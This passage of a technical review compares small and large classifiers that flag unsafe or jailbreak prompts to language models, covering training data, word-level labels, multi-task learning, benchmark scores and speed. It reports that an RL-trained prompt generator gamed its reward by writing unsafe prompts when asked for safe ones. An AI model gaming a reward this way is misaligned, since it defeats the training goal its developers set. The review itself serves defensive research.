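The last step was to build a generator of new prompts. They again used the classifier's loss to find hard examples, but left out the hardest 20% as probable errors. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining hard examples and used it to generate 10,000 prompts. They also trained a version of the generator with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), using the classifier's loss as the reward.

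| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuardMix F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 49.2 | 44.2 | 82.9 |
| Original data, cleaned | 58.9 | 43.4 | 86.7 |
| Original data plus 100,000 synthetic prompts | 58.9 | 66.6 | 77.6 |
| Original data plus 1 million synthetic prompts | 55.4 | 56.5 | 85.5 |
| Three public datasets combined and cleaned | 68.6 | 73.7 | 81.8 |
| The same plus 10,000 prompts from the tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 | 84.8 |
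| The same with reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 77.6 | not reported |
| The same with a second round of it | 47.0 | 69.4 | not reported |

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. It measures how well the classifier ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones, whatever the threshold.

On both datasets, cleaning the original data raised F1 at least as much as adding a million synthetic prompts. The larger synthetic set also did worse on ToxicChat than the smaller one. The largest gain on ToxicChat, from an F1 of 55 to 77, came from keeping only the synthetic prompts whose vectors were similar to those of real ToxicChat prompts. This is strong evidence that style matters, but an operator needs a sample of real traffic to use such a filter.

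The tuned generator lowered the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat by 11 points but raised its AUPR by almost 5. The classifier ranked prompts better, but its default threshold no longer suited the data, so a new threshold might recover the lost F1. Adding reinforcement learning, the method named in the paper's title, gave worse results on both measures than tuning alone.

Ilin and colleagues found the cause when they read the generated prompts. The generator had learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. This is an easy way to earn a high reward because the mismatch produces a high classifier loss. If the generator is asked for a safe prompt and writes an obviously unsafe one, a good classifier gives "safe" a probability of perhaps 0.05. The loss is then 3.0, which few correctly labelled prompts would reach.

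DuoGuard's harmfulness ratings should catch the crudest cases of this kind. But the generator is told to write prompts that are "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation", whether safe or unsafe, so many will be borderline cases, where labels are least reliable. Keeping only the prompts that the classifier appears to get wrong then raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 5% of the generated prompts have the wrong label and that the classifier classifies 90% of all prompts correctly. Out of 1,000 prompts, it misclassifies 95 with correct labels. It also correctly classifies 45 with wrong labels, and these look like mistakes too. So 45 of the 140 prompts added to the training data, about a third, are mislabelled.

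### Word labels from two leading questions

None of these pipelines labels individual words. To get word-level labels, Islam and Surdeanu exploit a known weakness of language models, their tendency to go along with the assumption in a question. They ask GPT-4o-mini why each training prompt is considered safe and, in a second question, why it is considered unsafe. Both times they request a list of words or phrases as evidence. The answer form has fields for both verdicts, so the model can reject the assumption.

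GPT-4o-mini's answers are used only if they match the dataset's own label for the prompt. For an unsafe prompt, it has to answer "unsafe" both times, which means contradicting the first question. If it does, the words that appear in both lists are labeled "unsafe" and all others "safe". If either answer is wrong, the prompt gets no word labels.

One example is a request to hack into an account and steal personal data. When asked why the request is safe, GPT-4o-mini replied that it was unsafe and listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". When asked why it is unsafe, the model listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". Only the words in both lists are kept, which are "hack", "steal", "personal" and "data".

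For a safe prompt, the procedure keeps the words that appear in both lists of "safe" words. But LEG has only two labels for words, and it also labels harmless words in unsafe prompts "safe". So every word in a safe prompt presumably gets the same label, and the lists add no information.

The two questions are a sensible test of whether GPT-4o-mini's verdict is stable and matches the dataset. They test the words it cites less well, because a model can correctly judge a prompt unsafe twice and cite the same irrelevant word each time.

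### Comparing the word labels with a person's

To check GPT-4o-mini's labels, Islam and Surdeanu asked one expert to mark the unsafe words in 50 random test prompts from each dataset. Agreement between the expert and the model, measured with Cohen's kappa (which has the same scale as Fleiss kappa), was 0.54 on AEGIS2.0, 0.55 on WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about phrase length. For example, GPT-4o-mini would mark "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

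These values are moderate but hard to interpret without a second expert. The synthetic labels are as good as human ones if two people would also agree at about 0.55, but clearly worse if people would agree at 0.8. The ToxicChat value also depends mostly on three or four prompts, because under 7% of the dataset's prompts are unsafe and nearly all the words that matter in a random draw of 50 are in the unsafe ones.

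Islam and Surdeanu also used the expert's labels to score LEG's marked words against those of GPT-4o-mini, which they asked simply to find the unsafe words. For a second comparison, they retrained LEG on labels from a "jury" of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, where a word counted as unsafe only if all three marked it. The F1 scores against the expert were:

| | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
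|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| LEG base | 60.3 | 60.7 | 36.1 |
| LEG large | 66.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| LEG base, trained on jury labels | 50.0 | 38.7 | 24.8 |
| LEG large, trained on jury labels | 52.1 | 40.6 | 26.7 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG is not limited by the model that labelled its training data. This is plausible, since training on many examples can average out a labeller's random errors, but their comparison of LEG with GPT-4o-mini is uneven. GPT-4o-mini answered one question without being given the verdict, whereas LEG's training labels came from two answers and a check against the dataset. It would be fairer to compare LEG with those two-question labels, scored in the same way. The larger LEG also leads by only 3.5 points on WildGuardMix, which is a small margin on 50 prompts.

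In LEG's main results, which use GPT-4o-mini's labels as the reference, the largest LEG model scores 79.6, 75.8 and 66.0 on the three datasets. Its scores are 13 to 17 points lower on each when the expert's labels are used instead. Some of that gap is probably because GPT-4o-mini tends to mark short phrases and LEG has learned to do the same. A high score on the synthetic labels therefore overstates how well LEG's marks match a person's. Scoring on these labels also favours LEG over methods that were not trained on them, such as LIME and SHAP.

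The jury's poor result does not show that asking two leading questions works better than voting, because the labellers also differed, and GPT-4o-mini may be better at the task than the three small models. The jury's rule is also very strict, since it requires all three models to agree. If each model independently marked a given unsafe word 80% of the time, all three would mark it only 51% of the time, whereas the expert tended to mark more words than GPT-4o-mini. To separate the effect of the method from that of the labeller, LEG could be retrained on labels from the three small models using the two leading questions, or from GPT-4o-mini using a single plain question.

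### The prompts without word labels

The procedure produced word labels for 65.7% of the prompts in AEGIS2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat. Islam and Surdeanu argue that the missing labels do little harm. They retrained the 86-million-parameter LEG with word labels for random subsets of the prompts and scored its marked words:

| Share of prompts with word labels | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
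|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.9 | 71.8 | 54.4 |
| 40% | 75.2 | 72.5 | 57.4 |
| 60% | 76.5 | 73.1 | 58.8 |
| All available | 76.6 | 73.3 | 59.9 |

Going from 40% to full coverage adds between 0.7 and 2.5 points, so more labels of the same kind would help little. But the experiment removed labels at random, whereas GPT-4o-mini fails on particular kinds of prompts. It fails when the leading question changes its answer, and these prompts are likely to be ambiguous. It also fails when its answer stays the same but differs from the dataset's label. This could happen on many AEGIS2.0 prompts, because each is labelled according to its whole exchange.

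Dropping the word labels helps when a prompt's verdict is wrong, but it hurts when the request is disguised or borderline, because a reviewer would most want an explanation there. LEG still trains on the verdicts of all these prompts, so it can learn to call a borderline request unsafe without any training on which words justify that. The same procedure produced the word labels in the test sets, so the scores above can't show how well LEG does on such prompts.

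ToxicChat's high coverage also comes mostly from safe prompts, which make up more than 93% of the dataset and need no unsafe words. Coverage could be 85.8% even if every unsafe prompt had failed the check. LEG can learn which words to mark from about 350 unsafe training prompts at best. This may be why the largest LEG scores only 38.1 for its marked words on WildGuardMix after training on ToxicChat, against 66.7 after training on AEGIS2.0.

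Islam and Surdeanu don't report coverage separately for safe and unsafe prompts, or say whether the expert's 150 prompts include any that GPT-4o-mini failed on. People could mark the words in a few hundred of the failed prompts, and scoring LEG on those alone would show how well it handles the prompts that the procedure leaves out.

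## Does learning several tasks at once improve the verdict?

LEG's word labels exist to explain its verdicts, but training on them could also make the verdicts more accurate. Islam and Surdeanu say joint training helps both tasks. Their results support this well for marking words. Verdicts improve mostly on unfamiliar data, and some of that improvement may come from LEG's special loss rather than the second task.

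### How a second task can help or hurt

A verdict gives the encoder one label per prompt. For the twelve-word hacking prompt, the word labels add twelve more and show which words matter. This could discourage shortcuts. If most unsafe prompts in a training set open with a role-play, a classifier that learns only from verdicts can do well in training and on an in-domain test by reacting to role-play, but it will fail on a dataset of plain requests. A model that also has to mark "hack" and "steal" must represent those words in its encoder, where the prompt classifier can use them too. If joint training works this way, it should help more out-of-domain than in-domain.

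The drawback is that both tasks change the same parameters. Each task's loss has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that loss fastest. In its simplest form, training takes a small step of size η against the weighted sum of the verdict gradient g₁ and the word gradient g₂. With weights w₁ and w₂, the verdict loss then changes by about

−η (w₁|g₁|² + w₂ g₁·g₂).

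The word task speeds up learning of the verdict when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that g₁·g₂ is positive, and slows or reverses it when they point in opposing directions. For example, with equal weights, if the word gradient is twice as long as the verdict gradient and at 120 degrees to it, then g₁·g₂ = −|g₁|² and the step doesn't improve the verdict. Such conflicts probably hurt small models more, because a larger encoder has more parameters to divide between the tasks.

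### The same encoder with and without the word task

To measure the effect of the word task, Islam and Surdeanu trained single-task baselines for the two larger versions of LEG, using the same encoders but only the verdict labels. The table gives each baseline's unsafe F1 and the change with joint training.

| Trained on | Tested on | 86M baseline | Change with LEG | 304M baseline | Change with LEG |
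|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.4 | −0.8 ± 0.2 | 87.4 | +0.2 ± 0.1 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.2 | −0.4 ± 0.2 | 87.1 | +0.7 ± 0.3 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 76.6 | −7.9 ± 1.3 | 74.5 | +4.1 ± 1.0 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 75.0 | +0.6 ± 0.8 | 76.7 | +2.3 ± 0.3 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 57.1 | +10.5 ± 0.8 | 61.2 | +8.7 ± 1.5 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.1 | +1.0 ± 0.8 | 81.5 | +0.1 ± 0.1 |
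| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 57.9 | −2.6 ± 1.0 | 59.3 | +2.4 ± 2.6 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 72.8 | +5.8 ± 1.4 | 75.8 | +2.2 ± 1.2 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 65.1 | +1.6 ± 1.4 | 66.3 | +1.2 ± 2.6 |

In-domain, the larger LEG model beats its baseline on all three datasets, while the smaller one does worse than its baseline on all three. Out-of-domain, LEG wins 11 of 12 comparisons. Both results fit the expectations above.

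Many of the differences are small compared with the noise, though. Islam and Surdeanu trained each model three times with different random seeds (the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data). The ± figures are the standard error of the difference, √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations they reported. With only three runs per model, a difference should be about three standard errors to count as clear. Four of the 12 out-of-domain differences reach that level, and all four are gains. In-domain, the larger model's gain on ToxicChat is clear, and so are the smaller model's losses on AEGIS2.0 and ToxicChat. The 12 out-of-domain comparisons also come from only six pairs of models, each tested on two datasets, so the 11 wins are weaker evidence than 11 independent wins would be.

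The smaller model's large loss on ToxicChat comes mostly from its threshold, which made LEG flag too many safe prompts. When Islam and Surdeanu chose a better threshold on separate development data, LEG's F1 rose from about 69 to 75, less than 2 points below the baseline. The baseline had no such tuning and might have improved as well. The threshold could also explain some of LEG's gains. A baseline trained on AEGIS2.0, where half the prompts are unsafe, may flag too many prompts on ToxicChat, and joint training may have made the model flag fewer without making it better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, would separate these two effects, but Islam and Surdeanu report only F1.

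Their experiment with fewer word labels suggests that the number of labels hardly matters for in-domain verdicts. Going from 20% coverage to all the available labels changed the smaller model's verdict F1 from 86.9 to 86.6 on AEGIS2.0, from 86.2 to 86.4 on WildGuardMix and from 68.2 to 70.4 on ToxicChat, where the spread between seeds is about 2 points. They did not repeat the experiment out-of-domain, where word labels seem to matter more.

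### The contribution of the loss

LEG differs from the single-task baseline in both its loss and its second task. Its loss gives some verdicts extra weight based on word labels, which the baseline doesn't have. Islam and Surdeanu therefore retrained LEG with plain cross-entropy for both tasks, removing the polarization scores and the focal terms at the same time.

The comparison between the two versions covers 36 scores: verdicts and marked words, for two model sizes, three training sets and three test sets. The version trained with the full loss scored higher on 22 of the 36, including 17 of the 24 out-of-domain scores but only 5 of the 12 in-domain ones. These are single runs, and most of the differences are small enough that a new seed could produce them. The largest gain for a verdict was 3.9 points, for the 304-million-parameter model trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat.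 In that setting, the full LEG has a standard deviation of 3.1 points between seeds.

The version with plain cross-entropy also allows a cleaner test of joint training, which Islam and Surdeanu don't run. It keeps the word task but has none of the special loss terms, so it should differ from the single-task baseline mainly in the second task. It beats the baseline in only 6 of the 12 out-of-domain comparisons, with an average gain of 1.7 points. The full LEG, also scored on single runs, beats the baseline in 9 of 12, with an average gain of 2.9 points.

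Three results account for all of the 1.7 points. Models trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on ToxicChat gained 10.5 and 7.2 points, and the smaller model gained 5.6 when trained on ToxicChat and tested on AEGIS2.0. The other nine changes average slightly below zero. Comparing single runs with three-run averages is rough, so the count of six could easily have been four or eight. Still, the evidence that a word task improves verdicts in general is weaker than 11 wins out of 12 suggests. The results support a large gain between AEGIS2.0 and ToxicChat, but they don't settle whether the word task helps in other cases.

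### A larger gain for marking words

The benefit in the other direction is much clearer. Islam and Surdeanu also trained a word tagger, which uses the same encoder but learns only from the word labels. With the 304-million-parameter encoder, the F1 for marked words changed as follows from the word tagger to LEG:

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
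| AEGIS2.0 | 69.5 → 79.6 | 62.0 → 66.7 | 57.2 → 63.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 70.9 → 76.9 | 70.4 → 75.8 | 55.5 → 61.6 |
| ToxicChat | 52.0 → 52.8 | 47.9 → 38.1 | 45.5 → 66.0 |

The in-domain gains are between 5 and 20 points, far more than the spread between seeds. The smaller model gained between 6 and 22 points. Even with word labels for only a fifth of the prompts, the smaller LEG scored higher on all three datasets than the word tagger of the same size.

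Training on verdict labels probably helps the model tag words because it teaches the model to recognise safe prompts. Every word in a safe prompt presumably has the label "safe", so the model should mark none of them. This would also explain why the gain is largest on ToxicChat, where more than 93% of prompts are safe and a word tagger has many chances to mark a harmless word.

LEG does worse than the word tagger when trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix, although Islam and Surdeanu write that it consistently outperforms the tagger. The larger model trails by almost 10 points and the smaller one by more than 12. The link between the tasks may be the cause here too. If the model misjudges an unfamiliar kind of unsafe prompt as safe, it may also leave the words unmarked, whereas a separate word tagger could still mark them. Counting how many of the missed words are in prompts with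 a wrong verdict would test this explanation.

### Topics that were missing from training

If joint training teaches LEG what matters in a prompt, LEG should cope with kinds of harm that it has never seen. Islam and Surdeanu picked four risk topics in WildGuardMix at random, removed them from the training set and retrained the 86-million-parameter model. The F1 scores on the four topics were:

| Topic | Verdict, topic in training | Verdict, topic removed | Words, topic in training | Words, topic removed |
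|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe intent instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic. But three of the four held-out topics closely resemble topics that stayed in the training set. For example, WildGuardMix has a second misinformation category, and cyberattacks overlap with illegal activities. LEG does badly on the fourth topic, copyright, which is the hardest test because a request to reproduce a copyrighted book resembles little else in the dataset and contains no alarming words.

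The share of copyright prompts that LEG catches also falls more steeply than its F1 score. WildGuardMix gives these topic labels to unsafe prompts. If each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts, precision is always 100%, so an F1 of 87.3 means that LEG caught about 77% of the copyright prompts, and an F1 of 62.2 means that it caught about 45%.

Islam and Surdeanu did not run the single-task baseline on this test, so we can't tell whether the encoder would have done equally well on the missing topics without the word labels.

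### Learned and fixed task weights

LEG learns how to weight its two losses during training, but Islam and Surdeanu did not compare this with fixed weights. Research on other problems gives no strong reason to expect an advantage. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) repeats the early finding by Kendall and colleagues that learned weights beat the best fixed ones, but Kirchdorfer and colleagues later confirmed that fixed weights perform strongly after a thorough search. They object to such a search because the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of tasks. LEG has only two tasks, so there is only one ratio to search, and trying five values would take five short training runs.

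*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that the optimal values of learned weights cancel any constant factor in a task's loss. LEG gains little from this because its two losses start on a similar scale.

The same paper shows that the Adam optimizer, on which LEG's AdamW is based, cancels part of the effect of weighting the losses. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. The layer that labels words gets its gradient from the word loss alone, so doubling the weight of that loss doubles both the gradient and the average, and the step stays the same. In the shared encoder, the gradients from the two losses add up, so the ratio of the loss weights still affects the step.

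### Several labels for the whole text

In other guardrails, the additional tasks are further judgements about the whole text. These guardrails don't mark words, but they give an operator more than one verdict from a single model.

WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues built on the language model Mistral-7B, takes a prompt and a response as text and generates three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusal has a separate label because the harm labels don't show whether a response is a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, both an answer and a refusal are harmless, but only the refusal is a mistake.

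Rao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each question on the same data, which makes theirs the most direct test of joint training among these guardrails.

| F1 score | One joint model | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, public benchmarks | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuardMix | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Harmful prompts, jailbreak-style part of WildGuardMix | 85.5 | 84.2 |
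| Harmful responses, public benchmarks | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Harmful responses, WildGuardMix | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusals, responses to XSTest prompts | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusals, WildGuardMix | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Rao and colleagues write that the joint model is better on every task except refusals on XSTest, but joint training made almost no difference for a guardrail that checks only prompts. The joint model is slightly worse at judging prompts on the whole WildGuardMix test set, and the difference on public benchmarks is 0.1 points. The only large gain is 6 points in judging whether responses are harmful. That makes sense, because whether a response is harmful often depends on the request, and more than half of the training items are prompts without a response, which are no use for training a model that only judges responses.

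Raudra is a guardrail for detecting manipulation, with about 420 million parameters. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, describe it as the most advanced of five designs from their company, Javelin. It uses one encoder to predict two labels, jailbreak and prompt injection. Unlike LEG, which pools the token vectors once with one set of weights, Raudra pools them separately for each label, so the words that count most for a jailbreak can differ from those that count most for an injection. Each pooled vector then goes through its own small network. Datta and Rajasekar used a grid search to choose the weights of the two losses, which are fixed at 1.5 and 1.0.

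Datta and Rajasekar say that Raudra consistently performs best. The fairest comparison is with their simpler model Mahendra, which has the same encoder but pools the tokens only once. On the company's own benchmark, Raudra has a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for malicious and for safe prompts) of 95.3, against 93.2 for Mahendra. It also has a lower false positive rate on four sets of safe prompts, 5.2% against 8.7%. But it only matches Mahendra on ToxicChat's jailbreak labels, and it is 0.9 and 2.3 points behind on the two other public benchmarks for which they report macro F1.

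The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. All five designs predict both labels, so none of them is a single-task baseline, and Raudra and Mahendra also have different focal-loss settings. Datta and Rajasekar merged jailbreaks and injections into one "malicious" class for scoring, so the results don't show how well Raudra distinguishes the two. Changing the encoder had a much larger effect than changing the design. Replacing ModernBERT with NeoBERT, another recent encoder, lowered Raudra's macro F1 on ToxicChat from 88.1 to 64.3.

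In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues at DynamoAI (2025) treat each safety policy as a task. They put a description of the policy in front of the prompt, so one classifier can enforce many policies. They claim that this classifier, MultiTaskGuard, beats classifiers trained on a single policy. But MultiTaskGuard also had extra pretraining on a million synthetic samples covering 251,000 policies, which could explain some or all of its lead. The pretraining input also includes a written reason, which in the paper's example states that the prompt is unsafe, so a model can learn to read the answer from the reason without judging the prompt.

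### Writing the tasks into the input

GLiGuard, from Zaratiana and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs, also puts its tasks in the input. Its encoder started as DeBERTa-v3-base, which the middle version of LEG uses too. The input lists the name of each task and its possible labels, with a special marker before every label, followed by the text to be checked. The encoder produces a vector for each marker that combines information from its label and from the text. A small network, shared by all tasks, then turns each marker's vector into a score. For a task with one right answer, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For harm categories and jailbreak strategies, each label gets its own probability, so several can apply at once. The training loss is the sum of the losses of all tasks.

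GLiGuard's safety labels come from WildGuardMix, and GPT-4.1 added a harm category and a jailbreak strategy to each unsafe prompt. Every safe prompt was labelled "benign" for both, even though WildGuardMix contains more than 15,000 safe prompts that use jailbreak tactics. GLiGuard therefore learns to recognise tactics only in unsafe prompts, so the strategy task overlaps heavily with the safety task, which limits how much it can add.

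Zaratiana and colleagues tested whether the extra labels improve the final verdict on prompts. Under their rules, a harm category or jailbreak strategy can change a verdict from safe to unsafe but never the reverse.

| What can make a prompt unsafe (macro F1) | OpenAI Moderation | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
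| Safety label or harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety label or jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

Adding the harm categories raises the average score by 0.7 points, but the whole gain comes from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. Those two benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so flagging more prompts can't lower the score on them. On the three benchmarks that also contain safe prompts, adding the categories lowers the score by an average of 1.5 points. An operator whose traffic is mostly safe would probably do better with the safety label alone.

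All four rows come from one jointly trained model, so they compare ways of combining its outputs and don't show whether learning the other tasks improved the safety label itself. GLiGuard's design would make that easy to test. During training, Zaratiana and colleagues already randomly drop each task from the input with a probability of 5%. Dropping everything except prompt safety would produce the missing single-task baseline, with the same encoder and data.

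## How do small classifiers compare with large ones in accuracy, speed and false alarms?

WildGuard and AegisGuard, the guard that Ghosh and colleagues trained on AEGIS2.0, are full language models, each with about twenty times as many parameters as the largest LEG. LEG's verdicts are about as accurate as theirs on held-out data from its own training set, but it falls further behind on real chatbot traffic outside its training data.

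### Guards with the same training data

The fairest comparisons are between guards that learned from the same dataset, since they also learned the same definition of "unsafe". The unsafe F1 scores are as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | LEG xs (22M) | LEG large (304M) | Larger guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 (AegisGuard, 8B) |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 83.3 | 87.7 | 88.9 (WildGuard, 7B) |
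| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 57.8 | 78.6 | 82.2 (ToxicChat-T5-Large, 0.8B) |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 69.7 | 79.0 | 82.1 (AegisGuard) |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.9 (WildGuard) |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 56.6 | 70.0 | 75.6 (NemoGuard, 8B) |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 47.6 | 61.7 | 70.8 (WildGuard) |

Islam and Surdeanu give no ToxicChat scores for the two large guards. The scores in the last two rows come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing guard. NVIDIA's NemoGuard appears to be the released version of AegisGuard.

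In-domain, LEG large is within about a point of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter guards, a difference too small to rank them given how often annotators disagree. Out-of-domain, it trails them by 3 points on WildGuardMix and by 6 to 9 points on ToxicChat. It matches WildGuard on AEGIS2.0, but about a tenth of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts are nearly identical to prompts in the WildGuardMix training set. The large guards may do better on ToxicChat because broader pretraining helps them with the way real users write. A badly placed threshold could also explain part of that gap, because only 7% of ToxicChat prompts are unsafe and false alarms lower F1 sharply when unsafe prompts are rare.

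More training can also help a small encoder. GLiGuard started from the same encoder as LEG base and also trained on WildGuardMix, but for 20 passes instead of three, and on responses as well as prompts. Using only its safety label, it scores 85.7 on AEGIS2.0, against 82.1 for LEG base. (Zaratiana and colleagues call their scores macro F1. On a benchmark with only unsafe prompts, however, a two-class average would drop below 50 after a single miss, so scores of 99 there must be unsafe F1.)

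### Current guards

The larger classifiers released since WildGuard include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe.

| | Size | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 70.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
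| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 86.3 | 88.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 8B | 86.1 | 88.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 8B | 82.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.6B | 85.0 | 87.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.6B | 83.3 | 85.1 | 77.7 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 85.2 | 87.5 | not reported |

The GLiGuard scores come from Zaratiana and colleagues and the rest from *OpenGuardrails*. The two papers report identical scores on AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix for the guards they both cover. These scores probably come from a common source, so the match doesn't show that they are correct.

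Scores in this table depend little on model size. The 8B Qwen3Guard beats the 0.6B version by about 1 point on AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix in strict mode, while Llama Guard 4, the largest model, does worst. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) also reports a small gain from five times the parameters. Its 0.8-billion-parameter guard averages 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks and its 4-billion-parameter version averages 92.1, though these are the developers' own results.

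GLiGuard averages 87.7 over five prompt benchmarks, compared with 89.4 for the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen. On the three that also contain safe prompts, GLiGuard averages 80.6, PolyGuard-Qwen 82.8 and NemoGuard 83.1. Zaratiana and colleagues left out ToxicChat, the benchmark on which LEG performs worst.

Tests by other groups support the low ranking of Llama Guard. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a weighted F1 for harmful requests of 65.5 for Llama Guard 4 and 68.8 for the older, smaller Llama Guard 3. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests guards from several companies on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% correctly, compared with 82.8% for WildGuard and 81.0% for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. The 95% confidence intervals of the top two overlap. The Llama Guard models let through 97 to 99% of the harmless prompts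 but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to compare with other classifiers because it comes without a default policy, so its scores depend partly on how good the tester's policy is. *AprielGuard* (2025) and *Exstill* (2026) each supplied one. In *Exstill*, the 20B version did worse than the 4B Qwen3Guard on harmful prompts and responses, in English and in five other languages.

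Small classifiers can also fail badly outside their specialty. Semalith, a 184-million-parameter classifier, mainly detects prompt injection. Its developers' paper, *Semalith v1.4* (2026), reports that version 1.3 had an F1 of 22.0 on ToxicChat, compared with 69.1 for Granite Guardian 3.3.

### Two comparisons that mislead

Islam and Surdeanu present Llama Prompt Guard 2 as an established baseline that LEG beats easily. Its versions with 22 and 86 million parameters score 7.7 and 8.5 on AEGIS2.0. But Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, states that the model labels a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. A plain request for bomb-making instructions should therefore pass as benign. On Meta's private test of jailbreaks, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. LEG's lead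 on AEGIS2.0 reflects a difference in purpose, so it isn't evidence of which classifier is better designed.

GuardReasoner has the opposite advantage because its training data included all three sources. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that the AEGIS portion came from the first version of that dataset, so the model's score on AEGIS2.0 is only partly in-domain. In Islam and Surdeanu's tests, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.1 on AEGIS2.0, 89.0 on WildGuardMix and 74.8 on ToxicChat. LEG large, trained separately for each dataset, scored higher on AEGIS2.0 and ToxicChat. Its lead on ToxicChat is uncertain because *GuardReasoner* reports a score of 78.8 there, which would tie the two models.

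### Speed and memory

Islam and Surdeanu timed LEG on an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, running one WildGuardMix prompt at a time. LEG xs took 7.8 milliseconds per prompt and 1.0 GB of memory, LEG base 8.3 ms and 1.7 GB, and LEG large 14.6 ms and 3.1 GB. The times track the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters. LEG xs and LEG base both have 12 layers and take almost the same time, while LEG large has 24 and takes nearly twice as long. This is probably because one short prompt leaves most of the GPU idle, so most of the time is spent starting each layer's operations in turn.

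Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with three larger guards on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. None of the four writes out any reasoning.

| | Time for one prompt of 64 tokens | Time for one prompt of 1,024 tokens | Prompts per second, one at a time | Prompts per second, 16 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | 26 ms | 73 ms | 34 | 253 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 421 ms | 454 ms | 2.4 | 2.3 |
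| Qwen3Guard-8B | 426 ms | 486 ms | 2.5 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 85 ms | 314 ms | 11 | 20 |

ShieldGemma is by far the largest model, but it is much faster than either Qwen3Guard because it generates only "Yes" or "No", while Qwen3Guard writes a short structured answer. A decoder's speed can therefore depend more on the length of its output than on its size. Processing 16 prompts together raised the 8B Qwen3Guard's throughput almost eightfold but did not improve the 4B version's, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Zaratiana and colleagues also ran the decoders with a general-purpose library instead of software built for fast serving, which probably exaggerates GLiGuard's speed advantage.

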